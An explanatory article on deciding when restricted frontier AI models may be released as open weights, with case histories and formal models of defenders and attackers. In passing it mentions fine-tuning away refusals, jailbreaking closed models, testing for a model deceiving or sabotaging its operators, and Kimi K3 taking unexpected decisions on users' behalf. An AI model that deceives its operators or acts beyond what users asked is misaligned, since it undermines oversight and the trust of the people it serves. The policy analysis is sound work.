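# Deciding when restricted frontier AI models may be released as open weights

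## Open weights and why the timing of release matters

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download, run and modify. The companies behind the best-known AI services instead keep the weights on their own computers and sell access over the internet. The difference matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at a given date, because the skills that make them useful to programmers and biologists may also help someone attack a computer network or make a pathogen. Developers withhold the weights of many frontier models, partly for that reason and partly because they earn money from paid access. A model whose weights the public cannot get is a restricted model, even if millions of people use it through a website. Its developer may still release the weights one day,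 but it is hard to say when that should happen and what evidence should justify it.

### What weights are

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and predicts what text should follow. The weights are the numbers in that calculation that training has adjusted, and they hold what the model has learned. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of Meta's Llama 2 series at 3.3 million hours of graphics-processor time, or about $6 million at the cloud prices of February 2024. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, so anyone who downloads them pays only for the hardware to run the model.

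People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates how open most of them are. In software, the term implies that outsiders can read, change and redistribute everything needed to build the program. Most open-weight developers withhold their training data, and often their training code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. This matters less for risk than for science. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that access to the weights is the key to repurposing a model, whatever else the developer withholds.

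### The range of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts the ways of releasing an AI model into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable weights, and fully open. Hosted access usually means a website where people type requests. An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software send requests directly. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, describe the choice between open and closed as a false dichotomy, and place what people loosely call open source in the last two of Solaiman's levels.

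A developer can give different people different levels of access. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) uses the term "access regime" for the whole set of permissions a developer grants. In its example, a company gives a government safety institute the weights, lets trusted researchers train the model further through an API, and gives the public a chat window. Access can also differ between versions of a model. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted in a 2024 report that a company can build a closed consumer product on top of an open base model.

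The most important boundary on this scale is between hosted use and downloadable weights. Every request to a hosted model passes through machines the developer controls. According to the survey of earlier work in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Shevlane calls this structured access, which lets the developer enforce rules, monitor use and cut users off. Once the weights are downloaded, requests run on the user's own machine or a rented one, and the developer sees none of them by default.

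### What a developer gives up, and what users gain

Monitoring is the first safeguard a developer loses when it releases a model's weights. If it cannot see requests, it cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace a harmful use back to a person. Kapoor and colleagues allow one partial exception. When users run an open model on a dedicated hosting platform, the developer may persuade the platform to do some monitoring on its behalf.

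Once a model's weights are released, the developer also loses the ability to fix a flaw for all users at once, as the host of a closed model can. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. Users can also make a model stop refusing dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning weakened safeguards by accident.

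The last power a developer loses is the power to withdraw the model, and it matters most for what follows. A developer can take down its own download page and ask others to do the same, but it cannot delete the copies people already have or stop them from sharing those copies. Conditions attached to a release do not help much. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, from March 2023, as proof that limits on who may use a model are hard to enforce once the weights are out. Özcan and colleagues mention an allegation that Chinese users put Meta's open models to military uses that the licence expressly forbade.

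Deciding whether to release a model's weights means comparing the imperfect control developers have over a hosted model with the almost total lack of control they have after release. Users trick closed models into answering forbidden questions, and thieves may steal the weights. Kapoor and colleagues write that developers of closed models can "in theory" restrict or block misuse.

Users gain most of the control that the developer gives up. A hospital can run the model on its own premises and keep patient records there. A company can adapt it to a language or trade that the developer never considered. A researcher can study the model's inner workings or repeat an experiment on an old version that a commercial host would have retired.

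### A choice that runs one way

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date but cannot take them back once they are released. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of risk management for open weights, and the most prominent opponents in the present dispute do not contest it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models, accepts that released weights are beyond the original developer's control. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who declined to sign the letter, wrote the same month that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks spread across countries irreversibly.

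Because publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, waiting can be valuable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 10 a year for three years, after which newer models replace it. Suppose also that it has a one-in-five chance of having an undiscovered dangerous capability, which would cause damage of 100 if the model were published. Publishing today is worth 30 minus 20 on average, or 10, so it is better than never publishing. If the developer instead waits a year while testers check for the capability, there is a four-in-five chance that they find nothing and it can publish for two years of benefit, worth 20. Otherwise, it keeps the weights private. The average value of waiting is therefore 16. Waiting is better despite the lost year because the developer can still withhold the weights if the testers find a danger, which it could not do after publishing.

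Economists call this option value, and it is easy to overstate. If nobody learns anything from the year of testing, the developer then faces the same gamble with a smaller benefit, and the net value is 20 minus 20, or zero. If a rival publishes an equally capable model soon after the wait begins, most of the damage happens anyway, and the developer has given up a year of benefit for very little. A delay is worthwhile only if something useful happens during it and the people it is meant to stop cannot get the capability elsewhere.

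Waiting also harms particular people. Kembery and Reed name safety researchers who cannot do their work without deeper access, members of the public who go without useful applications, and groups who lose any say over a technology that a few firms control. The NTIA warned in 2024 that a ban on publishing weights would limit the evidence that regulators and researchers need to judge whether the ban was right. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds defenders to those harmed. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal a restricted model or find another route to a comparable capability, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software probably cannot, so restriction may delay the volunteer for longer than the attacker.

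Withholding weights also has irreversible effects, because time lost to a restriction cannot be recovered, but it keeps open the choice to release them later.

### Marginal risk

The harm a release could do depends heavily on what people can already get. Kapoor and colleagues built their analysis around marginal risk, which is the additional risk an open model poses to society compared with closed models, older technologies such as web search, or another sensible reference point. The NTIA adopted much the same definition.

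The effect of releasing a model's weights depends partly on what is already public. Suppose a model is very good at finding exploitable flaws in software. In January no comparable tool is public, so releasing the weights would give this skill to thousands of people who lack it. By October another company has released the weights of an equally capable model. Releasing the first model would now add little, since anyone who wanted the skill could have downloaded it already. A refusal that was right in January may therefore serve no purpose by October, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

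Something close to the October case occurred in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on hands-on knowledge relevant to biological weapons before releasing it. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, but leading open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably, so on that test at least, the release gave the public little it did not already have.

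Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the risk that open models add. An analyst should name the threat and who would carry it out; describe the existing risk without open models; describe existing defences; show what open models add to the risk; assess how easily society could defend against that addition; and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They also tried the steps on two cases themselves. They found that open image models had added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users could tune the models to a particular victim. They judged the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws.

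That second judgement dates from February 2024 and rested on a stated assumption that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools. Companies now restrict models because of what the models can do in this area, so an analyst would have to repeat the six steps before relying on that finding about marginal risk.

The concept has limits that matter for release decisions. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework offers no way to weigh benefits against risks, leaves out the cost of not releasing a model, and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Also, if each developer compares its model only with the last one published, the added risk can look small at every release even as the total risk grows large.

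### Whether, when and who decides

Arguments about open weights often conflate three separate questions: whether a given model should ever be public, when it should be released, and who decides. The timing may be set by a calendar date or by an event, such as an equally capable model appearing elsewhere. People who agree that a model should eventually be open may still disagree about the year, or about whether the developer or a regulator should confirm the release.

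The existing literature is strongest on the first question. Seger and colleagues, for instance, advise against unrestricted release of the most capable systems and suggest staged or gated access instead. On timing, the NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not justify restrictions then, but also did not show that they would never be justified. On who decides, *MAIAM* departs from earlier proposals by having regulators rather than developers administer tiers of access.

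Developers have mostly made release decisions themselves, with little formal procedure. Kembery and Reed describe these decisions as ad hoc and opaque. They quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying that the company would not publish a model if a qualitative change in its abilities made that irresponsible, and note that Meta had not explained how it would identify such a change. They propose that companies commit in advance to the conditions under which they will widen or withdraw access, and keep reviewing each decision whatever its outcome. But even a careful company controls only its own releases. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard in 2025, and noted that one firm may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open.

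Developers also have more options than releasing or withholding the weights, and Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the weights and serves users through a hosted or gated system that it can monitor and shut off. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders receive the model early and the public gets the weights at a set later time. The developer may instead publish the weights immediately with default safeguards, which a skilled attacker can remove but which may still deter a casual one. Or it may publish them immediately with minimal restrictions, which spares both legitimate and malicious users the inconvenience of safeguards.

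### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Open models have come close to the frontier. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the Chinese model Kimi K3 as approaching the performance of the leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. Meanwhile, companies are restricting access to some of their own models. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release decisions, uses Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, which has strong cyber capabilities, as its main case. When the gap between open and closed models is narrow, such restrictions are useful for less time, and there is less time to find out how a restricted model could be misused.

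The companies disagree publicly about what should follow. Kimi K3 prompted the open letter of July 2026, which Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and many others signed, but Anthropic did not. Amodei replied that he did not want a ban, but did want mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reported that in November Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, called Amodei's attitude "medieval obscurantism". The US government has so far tended to side with the signatories. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, the Trump administration told leading developers over the summer that it would not run even its voluntary safety tests on open-weight models.

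## Releases that were delayed or made in stages

Developers choose their own timing, so the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights varies widely. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI have each published weights on the day they announced a model. Moonshot AI waited eleven days with Kimi K3, Z.AI two weeks with GLM-5.3, and OpenAI almost nine months with GPT-2 in 2019. These waits are hard to compare because some developers spent the time on safety tests, while others spent it on software compatibility or kept a model closed for commercial reasons.

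### Four dates for each release

Commey proposes recording four milestones for a release: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and the point at which a particular kind of user has the model working. People usually quote the time from the announcement to the publication of the weights. The date of hosted access also matters, because a developer can watch how people use a hosted model and may learn something before it gives up control.

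The point at which people can actually use a model is the hardest milestone to assign a date to, because it differs from user to user. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models run on. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good home computer has. An amateur could run the smaller gpt-oss on the day OpenAI published it, but would have had to rent a cluster to run Kimi K3.

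Some people may also have to wait after a model is published for a version they can run. By 6 September 2026, Z.AI's page for GLM-5.3 on the hosting site Hugging Face listed 37 quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits in less memory. Each copy may allow people who could not run the original to use the model.

### GPT-2: nine months in steps

OpenAI announced its text-generating model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It published a small version immediately but held back the larger ones because it feared that people would use them to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released two intermediate versions in May and August, and the largest on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. Commey calls this the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. OpenAI offered no hosted service for GPT-2, but releasing the smaller versions first gave it a chance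 to see how people used a weaker model before it published a stronger one, which is part of what a hosted preview does now.

Several outside research groups got early access to the full GPT-2 model to study its risks. When OpenAI released the model publicly, it reported that readers found its text convincing, that extremists could fine-tune it to write propaganda, and that software had difficulty telling its output from human writing. OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It had not published a threshold for stopping the staged release before the full model, and it could not directly monitor how people used the smaller versions.

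### Same-day releases and the testing that came before

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 on the day it announced the model in July 2024. DeepSeek did the same in January 2025 with R1 and six smaller models distilled from it, as did OpenAI in August 2025 with gpt-oss. Measured from the announcement, none of the three releases was delayed.

That figure is misleading for gpt-oss. In July 2025, The Exchange Asia's *Chinese AI Firm Moonshot Launches Open-Source Model Kimi K2* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the company's open model, expected the following week, saying it needed more safety testing. The article does not name the model, but it was almost certainly gpt-oss, which OpenAI published the next month. Before publishing it, OpenAI fine-tuned the model adversarially to see how dangerous someone else could make it.

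Counting from the announcement therefore makes gpt-oss look hastier than Kimi K3, although OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for safety and Moonshot gave no safety reason for its eleven-day gap. A better record would also include the date the developer had a finished model ready to publish. Outsiders seldom know that date, and here they can reconstruct part of the timeline only because Altman announced the postponement.

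### Kimi K3: eleven days of preparation

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and opened hosted access the same day through its website, apps and API. In the announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised the full weights by 27 July. It explained that it was working with inference partners, which run models for paying customers, and with the maintainers of open-source software to make the rollout reliable. The model's new design does not suit the usual method of storing and reusing work on repeated prompts, so Moonshot wrote a replacement method for use in vLLM, a program that many companies use to serve models.

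The announcement mentions no safety test during the eleven days and no finding that would have postponed the release of the weights. It lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations, warning that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. Moonshot advised users to write stricter instructions and did not treat the problem as a reason to delay the weights.

Moonshot had also publicly committed to a date. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the Hugging Face page where the weights were due to appear, showed a countdown to 27 July and, shortly before it ended, a count of 230 people waiting. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that the company published the weights on that date, along with a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure.

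Moonshot also had a commercial reason to publish the weights. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers that Moonshot could not. A longer delay would have left those customers waiting or sent them to a rival.

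### GLM-5.3: two weeks for safety

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company was concerned about the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI describes this skill as "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected as the company scaled up the last phase of training. But Axios also reported that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, so the company can only have been surprised by how well the training worked.

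Z.AI widened access to GLM-5.3 in three steps, according to Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at the company. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered broader access and an API, and released the weights last. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Z.AI reserved the most sensitive exploit features for the vetted partners and trained the model to reject malicious requests while still helping with legitimate defensive tests. Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects' code with a GLM model if their maintainers asked.

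Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety as a public justification for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI is Z.AI's partner in the framework by Tse and colleagues, so he is not fully independent of Z.AI. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with the standing ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills are at or near the best available.

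Z.AI published the weights after the two weeks, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. It is less clear what would have made it wait longer. Tse and colleagues write that publication waited until safety evaluations and release preparations "were complete". A developer can complete an evaluation whatever the result, so this describes a schedule more than a test the model had to pass. Their framework says a developer should suspend a release if a model crosses certain red lines, but they do not say how GLM-5.3 measured up against them. The model's page gives scores for coding and hacking but none for safety. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the partners found, whether Z.AI changed anything as a result, or whether any change survives fine-tuning.

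The two-week delay also probably did less to hold back a well-funded attacker than it would have for an entirely new model. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.AI had published on 16 June, and all of its improvement comes from later training. A capable group that wanted a better hacking model in August could have started from GLM-5.2 and tried similar training itself, although most people could not have done so in two weeks.

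### Muse Spark: six months of keeping a product closed

Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and released an open-weight version, Muse Spark Open, in October. An Indian Express editorial attributed the change to competition, saying that Chinese companies had come to dominate open-weight models and that Meta wanted the United States to remain competitive. The editorial mentions no safety finding that prevented an open release in April or allowed one in October. Muse Spark Open is also a separately named version designed for coding and long autonomous tasks, so Meta may not have withheld the same weights for six months.

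Even so, the wait may have lowered the release's marginal risk, whatever Meta's reasons. The Indian Express reports that three Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8, scored higher than Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well models complete coding tasks through a command line. The test does not measure dangerous skills, and nobody could call the release harmless without making the same comparison for those. If the Chinese models also had stronger dangerous skills, the release's marginal risk would be lower only because rivals had published first, and society would be no better protected than before.

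The table sets the cases side by side. The intervals run from the announcement to the publication of the weights.

| Model | Announced | Hosted access | Weights published | Interval | Who had it first | Reported use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | None from OpenAI | Largest version on 5 November 2019 | 264 days | Outside research groups | Studies of credibility, misuse and detection |
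| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Not a separate stage | Same day | None | No public early stage | None after announcement |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Not a separate stage | Same day | None | No public early stage | None after announcement |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Not a separate stage | Same day | None, after an earlier postponement | No public early stage | Safety testing before announcement |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Same day | 27 July 2026 | 11 days | Hosted users and inference partners | Software compatibility |
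| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | After the first partner tests | Late August 2026 | About 2 weeks | Vetted security partners | Safety evaluation and stronger safeguards |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | April 2026 | October 2026, as Muse Spark Open | About 6 months | Users of the closed model | No safety work reported |

Safety was the stated reason for delaying GPT-2 and GLM-5.3, and for the earlier postponement of gpt-oss. Kimi K3 was delayed for logistical reasons, and competition best explains both Meta's timing and its change of course. A company can have several motives at once. A safety delay also gives the developer some extra weeks as the model's only seller. Defenders may also gain time from a delay made for commercial reasons.

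### Staged release as a stated policy

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by Thinking Machines Lab on 31 July 2026, gives the fullest account of how staged releases should work. The American AI company had recently released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It argues that a safe release depends on both the model and the readiness of the people who must defend against its misuse. It proposes widening access in steps, choosing at each one the most open option that the evidence supports.

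Defenders first send requests to the hosted model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The company's example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Vetted defenders may then fine-tune the model to build protective tools. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

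Vetted safety researchers get deeper access to examine the model's internal workings. Thinking Machines points out that people know how shallow trained refusals are only because researchers could study open weights. The public then gets monitored access, which may reveal patterns of misuse before the controls are removed. Publishing the weights is the last step, and the company says a model need not reach it.

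Hosted fine-tuning is the most distinctive part of the proposal. A customer trains the model using its own data and methods, but the weights stay on the provider's machines. Thinking Machines accepts that this allows worse misuse than ordinary hosted access, since a customer might train the safeguards away, but the provider can still monitor the work and cut the customer off. The company sells a service of this kind, Tinker, so the proposal also suits its business. That doesn't discredit the argument, but it may be a reason to ask an outsider how much of the benefit of open weights such a service delivers.

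Thinking Machines did not take Inkling through this whole sequence in public. It tested the two models itself and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for signs that the model might deceive or sabotage its operators. The company also trained and tested versions that complied with harmful requests. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

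That conclusion rests on a comparison with models that anyone could already download. It would not apply to a model well ahead of them, and Thinking Machines says that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier. The company has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one step to the next, what should pause the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It promises a more detailed framework with stop conditions. Until that is published, the policy sets out a sensible order of steps but leaves the developer to judge when to take each one.

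The company also notes that any staged release is difficult because defenders learn by working with the model, but each additional group with access might misuse or leak it. Moving slowly also has a drawback, because defenders who practice on an old model may be preparing for outdated threats.

### Whether any delay reduced harm

None of these cases shows that a delay reduced harm. Showing this would require knowing what defenders fixed before the weights were released and what attackers would have done with the model if they had gotten it earlier.

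GPT-2 has the longest record of any staged release. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but that finding fits equally well whether the delay worked, the model was never very dangerous, or nobody noticed the misuse. No comparable model was released without a delay under the same conditions, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The nine-month delay did produce knowledge about the credibility and detection of the model's output, which is a benefit even if it prevented no harm at the time.

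GLM-5.3 comes closest to a case where someone could test whether a delay helped, because Z.AI keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found. Around the time of the announcement, the news digest news.baeke.info (2026) reported that the ledger held 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, which runs on much of the world's computing equipment. Z.AI had disclosed 53 flaws and kept the other 2,383 under embargo, withholding the details, as is normally done to give maintainers time to prepare repairs. The two-week delay would have done some good if maintainers had repaired most of these flaws before the weights came out. Otherwise, anyone with enough hardware could then download a model able to find many of the same flaws.

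The embargo figures are inconclusive, because a flaw can stay under embargo after it is repaired, and a published repair protects only the people who install it. But 2,383 repairs in two weeks would be a great deal to ask of maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. According to the digest, Z.AI found the flaws together with security teams in China, so it is unclear how many defenders elsewhere had any head start.

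Two weeks is also short for an outside evaluation. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation finished assessing Z.AI's previous model, GLM-5.2, on 8 July, 22 days after Z.AI published the weights (CAISI, 2026). At that pace, even an assessment of GLM-5.3 that began on the day of the announcement would have finished about a week too late to influence the decision.

By 6 September, Z.AI's page showed 410,074 downloads of the model in the preceding month. One company may account for thousands of these, but the figure suggests that a developer could achieve little by changing its mind a week or two after publication.

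The choice of cases is also biased. The table includes only models whose weights were eventually made public, so readers cannot tell from it how often testing leads a developer to keep a model closed. It would omit a company that found something alarming and quietly dropped its plans to release a model, though waiting may have done the most good in such cases.

Commey argues that developers and reviewers should record, as each release happens, which defenders received the model, how long they took to put a protection in place, and whether substitutes were available in the meantime. This evidence is missing, and without it nobody can tell a real head start from privileged access that never led to better protection. For GLM-5.3, a first step would be to compare each repair date in the ledger with the date Z.AI published the weights.

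## What a waiting period can and cannot achieve

Nobody has recorded enough about a delayed release to measure what the delay achieved. A formal model cannot supply the missing facts, but it can show which ones would settle the question. Commey uses such a model to compare four release policies and work out when a restriction delays defenders longer than the attackers it targets.

### Three groups and the time each must wait

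Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the resources to look for other ways to get the capability. They may steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through a middleman or download a foreign release. Opportunistic misusers lack these resources, and their number grows as access becomes easier. Distributed defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that could use the capability to protect systems.

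In Commey's model, adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time while a restriction lasts. The yearly rates, λ_S for adversaries and λ_D for defenders, are constant, so a group's chance of finding a substitute in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has already waited, and its average wait is 1/λ years. The baseline rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add.

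A substitute counts only if it is good enough at the specific capability under review. A rival model may find software flaws equally well but still be unable to break into a network unaided, so a reviewer would need a separate λ for each dangerous skill. The reviewer also cannot read λ off a benchmark chart. The International AI Safety Report (2026) estimated that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, but someone who steals a model does not have to wait for an open release, and a small charity may be unable to run an openly released model.

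### How the model scores a policy

The four policies are controlled access, a defender-first window followed by publication, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Commey gives each policy r a welfare score:

W(r) = ∫ exp(−ρt) · [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r

Here b_r is the yearly benefit from the policy, H_r is the yearly harm, and I_r is a one-time loss that reflects the fact that published weights cannot be recalled. The integral runs from the release decision onward, with no end date. The discount rate ρ makes later benefits and harms count for less. Its baseline value of 0.35 is steep, so a harm one year away counts for about 70% of the same harm today.

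Most of the harm depends on the capability gap between sophisticated adversaries and defenders, and the harm rises faster as that gap widens. The gap widens when adversaries acquire the model or a substitute and narrows when defenders do. It narrows further when many different defenders take part, because a volunteer in one country may look after code that nobody elsewhere examines.

Opportunistic misuse is a separate source of harm. In the baseline, default safeguards deter 62% of the misuse that minimally restricted weights would cause, but they also make legitimate defensive work 13% less effective. Under controlled access, only 4% of that misuse remains. In this model, safeguards stop only amateurs, because sophisticated adversaries can remove them without effort.

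### Who gains from a restriction, and who from a release

While a restriction lasts, each group's discounted time with the capability is λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)], which rises with λ. Sophisticated adversaries therefore have more access time than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. At the baseline rates, adversaries have 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders have 1.90. Both groups would have 2.86 under immediate release, so the restriction reduces adversaries' access by 0.77 discounted years and defenders' access by 0.95.

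These are averages. With the same rates, defenders would still find a substitute before the adversaries about 42% of the time.

A regulator may care more about a particular date, such as a year from now. Commey shows that immediate release adds an expected q · exp(−λt) at time t for a group to which the capability is worth q, where exp(−λt) is the probability that the group would still have no substitute. After a year at the baseline rates, that probability is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders, so release adds more for defenders if the capability is worth the same to both.

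This result is easy to reverse. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ_S = 0.2 a year and defenders at λ_D = 1.5, then after a year release adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders, because most defenders would have had a substitute anyway. Even if adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, at rates of 2 and 0.5, release adds slightly more to adversaries if the capability is five times as useful to them as to defenders.

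Opportunistic misusers have a λ close to zero, so release gives them nearly the full value of q at any date. Withholding weights therefore works best against the least capable attackers. The argument that foreign intelligence services will get the capability regardless may be right, but it doesn't apply to this group.

### When open release overtakes control

To find the point at which open release becomes better than controlled access, Commey uses a simpler version of the model in which harm rises in proportion to capability. The only unknown is how fast sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. The faster they do, the less a restriction achieves, so the case for release strengthens steadily with λ_S. If the two policies change places at all, they do so once, at

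λ_S* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

The quantity θ is the net harm of release if adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the capability permanently from today. Release breaks even when a share θ of that second harm would happen despite the restriction.

With ρ at 0.35 and θ at one half, the threshold is 0.35, so release is better if adversaries need less than about three years, on average, to find a substitute. That limit falls to about 11 months when θ is three quarters and about four months when θ is nine tenths. If θ is 1 or more, release is worse however quickly adversaries find substitutes, because opportunistic misuse or the irreversible loss outweighs everything else. If θ is zero or less, release is at least as good even when adversaries have no alternative.

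The threshold is lower when defenders are more productive, as long as release reaches enough additional defenders to outweigh the friction from safeguards. Two people who agree on how fast adversaries will catch up may therefore still disagree about release, because one expects much more from volunteer defenders.

Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute for the model. Withholding the model does not stop that state, but safeguarded release is still better only if the harm that defenders prevent and the other benefits of openness together exceed the extra opportunistic misuse by more than ρ times the irreversible loss.

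### Whether defenders finish in time

A defender-first window is useful only if the selected defenders put a protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. Suppose that defenders complete this work at a constant rate μ and that the window lasts τ years. The probability of success is

P = μ / (μ + λ_S) · (1 − exp(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The fraction is the probability that defenders finish before adversaries find a substitute, given unlimited time. The bracket is the probability that at least one of these events happens before the window closes. Lengthening the window can increase only the bracket.

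The table shows the formula's results for three pairs of rates. A μ of 2.5 means defenders take just under five months on average, and a μ of 0.5 means they take two years.

| Defenders' rate μ | Adversaries' rate λ_S | Two weeks | Three months | One year | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

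In the last row, a full year gives defenders an 11% chance, and an unlimited window would barely improve it. In the middle row, a second year adds almost nothing, while doubling the defenders' speed raises their one-year chance from 45% to 62%. Once a window is a few months long, funding for testing and installing repairs may help more than extra time.

Very short windows fail for a different reason. Adversaries are unlikely to find a substitute in two weeks, but defenders who need five months are unlikely to finish either. A window as short as the one Z.AI used for GLM-5.3 would make sense if defenders worked much faster. If they averaged two weeks and λ_S were 0.95, their chance of finishing in time would be about 62%. The formula can't predict how fast real defenders work, so that has to be measured.

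P also describes a single representative deployment. The chosen defenders may look after only a small share of vulnerable systems, so a success rate of 70% does not mean that 70% of those systems are safe. Commey does not account for failed repairs or for leaks from people with early access. Adding recipients may protect more systems, but each new recipient is another possible source of a leak or theft.

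The idea of a protected period comes from software security. Arora, Telang and Xu's *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008) modelled a planner who decides how long a vendor has to repair a flaw before the public learns of it. The best deadline in the model is long enough to allow a repair but short enough to make the vendor hurry. Commey's formula leaves out this incentive, because μ does not depend on the deadline. If defenders hurry when they know the publication date, an announced window may be worth more than the formula implies, and an open-ended one may be worth less.

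### A game between patches and exploits

*The Oracle's Gambit* describes more fully the work defenders must do during the window. It presents a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The developer chooses how long to keep a new model from adversaries, and a defender and an adversary then compete over one or more software flaws. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it. The adversary only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the shipped patch.

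Each step has a certain probability of success per one-week round, and the developer's new model raises these probabilities for whoever has it. In the central case, the new model is Claude Mythos Preview and the weaker, older one is Claude Opus 4.6. If both sides have Mythos, the estimated probabilities imply that the adversary needs about 7 weeks on average to build an exploit for a single flaw, while the defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. If the defender has Mythos and the adversary has only Opus 4.6, the adversary needs nearly 12 weeks. The defender can then ship the patch first, although full installation takes another nine weeks.

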